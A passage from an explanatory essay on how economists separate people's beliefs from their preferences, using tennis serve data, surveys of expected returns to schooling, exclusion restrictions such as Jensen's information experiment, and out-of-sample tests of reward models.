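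To determine a player's beliefs, Anderson and colleagues had to assume how far ahead the player plans, as well as fix the reward. Andy Murray won 72.1 per cent of his service games against Djokovic. If Murray thought only about the current point, the beliefs that best explain his serves imply a win rate of 71.8 per cent. If he planned the whole game, they imply 58.4 per cent, which would make him severely pessimistic. Anderson and colleagues chose between these assumptions by how well each fitted the records, and whole-game planning fitted best for only one of the ten pairings.

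Other evidence makes the mistakes look smaller. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* and found that men's win rates fitted the theory of optimal play very closely. Anderson and colleagues reply that tests on single points miss small errors that add up over a game. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50 to 55 per cent, his chance of winning the game rises from 50 to 62.3 per cent.

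Their estimated gains may still be too large, because the calculated strategy picks whichever direction looks best in the estimates, and some directions look good by luck. They checked for this by varying the estimates at random, and the strategy still did better than the players. But they centred the variations on the same estimates used to choose the strategy, so the check cannot remove all of the bias. They also acknowledge that a player may know things that aren't in the records, such as the state of his shoulder.

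The two studies concern different decisions, so a player could both enjoy rallies and misjudge directions. But one study estimates players' preferences by assuming what they believe, while the other estimates their beliefs by assuming what they prefer, and we can't tell from the match records alone which is right.

### Asking people what they expect

Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they believe. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Robert Jensen asked schoolboys in the Dominican Republic how much they thought secondary school would raise their earnings. They expected very little gain, although the measured gain was large. An economist who assumed rational expectations would have concluded that boys who left school early cared little about money or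 strongly disliked school.

Wiswall and Zafar's students overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31 per cent on average. Suppose these women actually earn 1.5 times as much as women with humanities degrees, and a student makes the average error about economics but is right about humanities. She then believes the ratio is 1.97. Since ln 1.97 is about 1.67 times ln 1.5, an economist who assumed that she knew the true ratio would overestimate the importance of pay to her by a factor of about 1.67.

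Few people would answer questions about all 180 probabilities in the bus example, and many round their answers or say "50 per cent" when they have no idea. Researchers therefore ask about a few important beliefs and assume the rest. They may also need to ask about actions. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), which also takes winning the point as the reward, compares college players' stated aims with their realised and optimal ones.

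### Variables that change only one side

An *exclusion restriction* is an assumption that some variable affects one part of a model and has no direct effect on another. To separate beliefs from rewards, an economist can look for something that changes what people expect but not what they want, as the forecast did for Clara. Jensen created such a change by telling boys at randomly chosen schools about the measured gain in earnings. Over the next four years, these boys completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at the other schools. If the information did not change what they wanted, the difference shows how beliefs about pay affect schooling.

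The rules of tennis also give a server different expectations on each serve. He gets a second chance if he misses the first and loses the point if he misses the second, but he should enjoy winning a rally equally on either. Dupuy compares each player's actual serves with what would have happened if he had hit his first serve twice or his second serve twice. Even assuming that players know their chances, these comparisons alone prove a preference for rallies in only 8 of the 151 players. For the others, the conclusion depends on further assumptions about how the chance of winning changes with risk.

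This restriction could also fail, because losing a point by missing twice may be embarrassing, and the reward would then differ between the two serves. A player who served cautiously to avoid embarrassment would seem to love rallies. Jensen's restriction, like Wiswall and Zafar's, would fail if hearing about earnings made the boys care more about money.

An exclusion restriction is a local form of independence of mechanisms. It requires only that a particular change to people's beliefs does not affect their rewards. Because the change and the people are specified, a critic can say exactly how the restriction might be false and sometimes collect evidence. For instance, a researcher could ask the boys how much they care about money before and after the talk. It is much harder to say what evidence would refute I(P:U) ≈ 0 for one person, since no program can compute the shared information.

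The local version can also hold when the general one fails. Boys who like school may expect it to pay well, just as students tend to like the subjects they think are lucrative. Their beliefs and tastes would then share information, contrary to I(P:U) ≈ 0. This would not affect Jensen's comparison, because he chose the schools at random, so the same association should exist in both groups.

An exclusion restriction, however, requires more of the economist, who has to find a variable that changes and know in advance that it affects information and not tastes, whereas the general condition was supposed to work on a single unchanging policy. An exclusion restriction also gives a narrower answer. The boys' response shows what a change in beliefs did, but not everything they believed beforehand. Clara's starting odds stayed unknown for the same reason.

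Each exclusion restriction needs its own defence. If preferences and beliefs came from separate processes, most things that changed one would leave the other unchanged, and this general principle might justify the restrictions all at once. The experiments on wishful thinking and attention show why economists can't assume this separation.

### Predictions as a substitute for the truth

Economists cannot observe the reward function of Zurcher or Nadal, so they check their models against behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of routes that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the model predicts drivers' habits under the same conditions, but a reward function that merely encoded those habits could predict the routes equally well.

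In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) treat predicting choices and recovering preferences as separate achievements. In their view, testing recovery requires either an intervention or data from a process whose true parameters are known. They find that travel research has produced little evidence from actual interventions.

Such tests exist elsewhere. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from Mexican families who were not paid to keep their children in school, and accurately predicted how payments changed the behaviour of families who were. Predicting the effect of a change like this is much stronger evidence than predicting more of the same behaviour, but it doesn't single out one reward function. Wrong reward functions can also predict some interventions correctly, as both accounts of the fiction reader did for the fee.

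Rawat and Rust conclude that there has been little work on whether people's poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimise. In tennis, a coach could at least test the first possibility by showing players accurate figures for how often riskier second serves land and win. Players who had underestimated those serves should start to take more risks, while players who enjoy rallies or don't believe the figures should carry on as before.
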